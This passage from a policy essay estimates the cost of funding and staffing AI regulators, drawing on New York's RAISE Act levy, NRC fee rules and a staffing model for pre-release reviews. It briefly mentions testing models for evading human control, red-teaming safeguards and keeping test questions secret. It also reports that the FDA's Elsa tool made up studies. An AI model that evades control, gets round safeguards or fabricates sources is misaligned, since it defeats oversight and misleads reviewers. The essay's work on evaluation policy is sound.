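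The office should not cost developers much, because the law doesn't require it to test models. If there are ten large developers, they would file 40 quarterly summaries a year, and DIGIT might also receive 50 incident reports. If each summary takes 60 hours to review and each incident takes 40, DIGIT would need 4,400 hours of review a year, or about five people who each spend 900 hours on it. With managers, lawyers and rule-writers, it might employ 12 people. At $250,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, or $300,000 per developer, which is 0.06% of the revenue of a company that has just crossed the threshold.

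DIGIT had little time to build this team. The governor announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and registration opened on 10 November. A week later the attorney general, who can sue developers for breaking the law, announced a separate enforcement unit that was still hiring (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The levy pays for "administering" the law, and it is unclear whether that includes the attorney general's lawyers. If it doesn't, DIGIT could have plenty of money to find violations while the unit that has to prosecute them waits for money from the state budget.

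"Pro rata" may also cause trouble, because the act doesn't define the basis for the proportions. Equal shares would favour the biggest companies, while shares based on revenue would favour a developer with few sales and a dangerous model. After the Meta and TikTok judgments, New York would be wise to settle the formula in a formal rule before it sends large bills. It should also publish its spending. The Commission has to report its costs to the European Parliament every year, but DIGIT's yearly report, due from 2028, doesn't have to include its costs.

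The penalties for not paying are fairly mild. DIGIT can demand a sum equal to the unpaid share and fine a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to register. But a large developer is not allowed to operate a frontier model in New York without registering and paying, and losing access to the state would cost far more than the levy.

A proposed second RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and closer scrutiny of how companies develop models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). If legislators used the same levy to pay for these new duties, they could avoid the kind of cost estimate that probably led to technician certification being dropped from California's SB 1246.

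The federal government is the greatest threat to DIGIT's income. President Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override them. The bill would authorize $100 million a year for a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). That is far more than New York is likely to spend, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money every year. A larger office could therefore replace DIGIT but lack its secure income.

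### Hourly billing at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges applicants for the time its staff spend on their case. If staff have more questions about a reactor design, the review takes longer and the applicant pays more. The NRC also charges every licensed power reactor a yearly fee of more than $5 million. Under a 2019 law, the two fees together must cover nearly all of the agency's budget, apart from items that Congress excludes.

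The NRC's fee rule for fiscal 2025 set the ordinary rate at $318 an hour, which covers managers, offices and computers as well as the reviewer's pay. At that rate, a 10,000-hour review would cost the applicant $3.18 million.

Although the NRC bills applicants by the hour, it can't hire whenever applications increase, because Congress decides how much it may spend. Yearly fees on existing reactors cover whatever the hourly bills don't, so extra applications lower those fees unless Congress also approves a bigger budget. When reactors close, the remaining ones have to cover the shared costs, so the 2019 law also limits how far their yearly fees can rise.

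In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress limited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly fee for advanced reactor applicants to the direct cost of reviewers' time. The reduced rate, $148 an hour, began in October 2025. It saves an applicant $1.7 million on a 10,000-hour review, and taxpayers cover the difference. Supporters argued that high fees discouraged start-ups, which may pay for years of review before they sell any electricity. An applicant who pays by the hour may also put off asking the regulator about a problem until it is expensive to fix.

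The lower rate need not weaken the review, since the NRC gets the money from elsewhere. Limiting the hours it can charge for is riskier. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to adopt fixed deadlines, including 18 months for a new reactor, and to enforce them by capping the total hourly fees it can charge for each review. Once a review reached its cap, each further hour would cost the agency money, so managers would have a reason to stop asking questions. Without a cap, however, an applicant has little protection against a slow or badly run review, because it cannot go to another regulator.

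An AI agency could combine the two approaches by funding permanent staff with a levy and billing by the hour for unusually long reviews. The levy would have to cover most of the cost, because a tester the agency hires only after an application arrives will probably start too late to help review it.

### Fewer cases and faster reviewers

Exempting smaller companies from some duties can save a regulator more staff time than working more efficiently. Companies below New York's $500 million revenue threshold do not have to file the quarterly summaries, so DIGIT does not have to read them. Legislators amended the act to use this threshold in place of an earlier definition of large developers based on computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The drawback is that a well-funded start-up with no sales can train a model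 as dangerous as any of its rivals' without filing the summaries. It would still have to report critical incidents, and its larger competitors would pay for DIGIT to handle those reports.

Thresholds based on computing power become outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed 10²⁶ operations, and the agency's workload grows even though the law hasn't changed. Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less computing, so some models that should be reviewed fall below the threshold.

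A developer may update a model every few weeks, and a full review of each version would overwhelm the agency. The agency could instead check every update briefly and choose one in ten at random for a fuller review, without telling the developer beforehand which ones. It should fully review every major new model, because one that it skipped could do a great deal of harm.

Software can also help an agency choose its cases. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) once assigned some workplace inspections at random, which let Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, measure their effect. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to pick the workplaces.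 The estimate comes from past data rather than a trial of the software. OSHA also had thousands of workplaces to choose from, and an agency overseeing five AI developers would gain much less from better selection.

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an AI tool that can help reviewers by summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. The agency said one reviewer had reported finishing in minutes work that used to take three days. The next month, current and former employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies and misrepresented real ones. Both accounts are anecdotes, and AI models have improved so much since then that Elsa's early errors are a poor guide to the tools a regulator could use now.

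The time a tool saves still depends on how much checking the reviewer has to do afterwards. Suppose reading and summarising take up 40% of a 600-hour review, and a tool cuts that part by three-quarters, saving 180 hours. If the reviewer then spends 100 hours comparing the summaries with the original files, the net saving is 80 hours, or 13% of the review. If tests showed that the tool rarely made errors, the reviewer would need to do only spot checks and could save most of the 180 hours.

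AI tools should help an AI regulator more than they help a drug reviewer, because much of the AI regulator's work is running tests on software. But the best tools come from the companies it oversees. The regulator should avoid relying only on a developer's model to evaluate that developer's next model, and it should keep its test questions secret from that developer.

### What a review before every release would cost

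In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a scholar of drug approval, and Carson Ezell doubt that drug-style approval would transfer easily to AI. They define approval regulation as a government licence granted only after a required minimum of experiments. They point out that a model is harder to define as a product than a drug is, that nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of some possible harms, and that several companies may contribute to one system. These problems also make the cost of approval hard to predict. If every fine-tuned version counts as a new product, for example, regulators could have several times as many cases to review.

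The estimate below assumes that an agency reviews 20 new frontier models a year and 40 updates to existing ones. A full review of a new model takes 4,000 hours:

- 300 hours to read the developer's safety report and the evidence behind it
- 2,400 hours to test for three dangers (hacking, help with biological weapons, and evading human control)
- 500 hours to try to get round the model's safeguards
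- 300 hours to examine the company's security and internal procedures
- 500 hours for legal work, a second opinion and the written decision

The total is about four months of work for six people, the size of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI. The agency spends 100 hours checking each update and another 2,000 on each of the four it picks at random, for an average of 300 hours per update.

Each reviewer provides 900 hours of review a year, as in earlier examples. The agency therefore needs

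(20 × 4,000 + 40 × 300) ÷ 900 = 92,000 ÷ 900 ≈ 103 reviewers.

Managers, incident staff and administrators add 30%. Each person costs $350,000, the figure that IFP used for CAISI. The low and high columns show how much the estimate depends on these assumptions.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models a year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Hours per new model | 1,500 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Updates a year | 20 | 40 | 80 |
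| Average hours per update | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Reviewers | 19 | 103 | 409 |
| All staff | 25 | 134 | 532 |
| Staff cost | $8.8 million | $46.9 million | $186.2 million |
| Computing per new model | $0.25 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Total yearly cost | $11.3 million | $56.9 million | $226.2 million |

The high estimate is 20 times the low one, mainly because it assumes both more models and deeper reviews, and the two factors multiply. In the low case, the agency mostly reads what companies send it and runs a few standard tests. That would cost only slightly more than CAISI's appropriation for 2026. An agency funded at that level can't independently test every model, even if legislators have promised that it will.

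Even the central estimate may be too low, because it assumes that work arrives evenly. If the agency has to decide within eight weeks, it needs about 29 reviewers for each new model. On average, three models would be under review at once, which would take nearly 90 reviewers. If six arrived together, the agency would need about 173, or the reviews would take almost 16 weeks. It could ask developers to announce their release dates in advance, but developers will often change those dates.

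Pay is also uncertain. If the 60 most specialised testers cost twice as much as the others, the central total rises by $21 million to about $78 million. That is probably a better use of money than budgeting for pay too low to attract them.

Private auditors could do some of the work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes from other industries to decide who should examine advanced AI. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could examine a company's governance and security, and run tests that only involve asking a model questions and reading its answers. If auditors did 1,200 of the 4,000 hours and the agency repeated a fifth of their work, the agency would need about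 105 staff instead of 134 and would save roughly $10 million a year. Stein and colleagues still expect that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this work.

The cost is small relative to the industry's revenue. If the developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.057% would cover the central estimate. Hiring enough staff would be harder. The EU's AI Office added about 26 enforcement staff a year, and at that pace an agency would need about five years to reach 134.

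### Should strict rules wait for the money?

Five years is a long time to wait, and there are good reasons to pass a strict law before the agency is ready. Companies often change their behaviour when a law is passed, because their lawyers, investors and customers expect them to comply. The RAISE Act makes large developers publish a safety framework and lets the attorney general sue them for breaking it. Journalists and former employees can compare the framework with what the company did, so public staff don't have to detect every violation themselves.

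This works best for duties that outsiders can observe, such as publishing a framework. Only someone with access can tell whether a developer's tests were any good, and many of Gujarat's auditors reported false results when nobody repeated their measurements. New York's RAISE Act also limits outside help, since it gives private citizens no right to sue over violations and, unlike California's similar law, doesn't protect whistleblowers. The attorney general does run a portal where whistleblowers can report.

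Supporters of passing the law first also argue that agencies get funding once a law gives them duties. A finance ministry is unlikely to fund inspectors for a law that doesn't exist, and the public's interest in AI safety may fade before the agency has finished recruiting. Their best example is the Digital Services Act, where the Commission built up its team of supervisors after the law had created both the job and the levy. NHTSA and CAISI are counterexamples, because NHTSA fell years behind on safety rules that Congress had ordered, and CAISI's appropriation stayed flat while the government gave it more to do.

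The law that gave the Commission's team its duties also gave it a source of income, while NHTSA and CAISI had to ask for money every year. It therefore seems reasonable to pass strict rules before the staff exist, but only once the law provides a way to pay them. The levy could start a year or more before reviews become compulsory, so that the agency has time to recruit and train people. Legislators should set the dates when reviews become compulsory in the law. If reviews began only when a minister declared the agency ready, a government that disliked them could delay them indefinitely by leaving posts empty.

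Companies and their allies can also use cost as a pretext for weaker rules. California's legislature, for instance, relaxed SB 1246's requirement for remote staff even though the change saved the state little or nothing. A levy on developers makes such pretexts easier to detect. If opponents object to a review because of its cost to taxpayers, legislators can offer to charge developers instead. Anyone who still objects must have another reason, possibly a good one such as delay to useful products or a shortage of qualified testers, which legislators can then debate openly.
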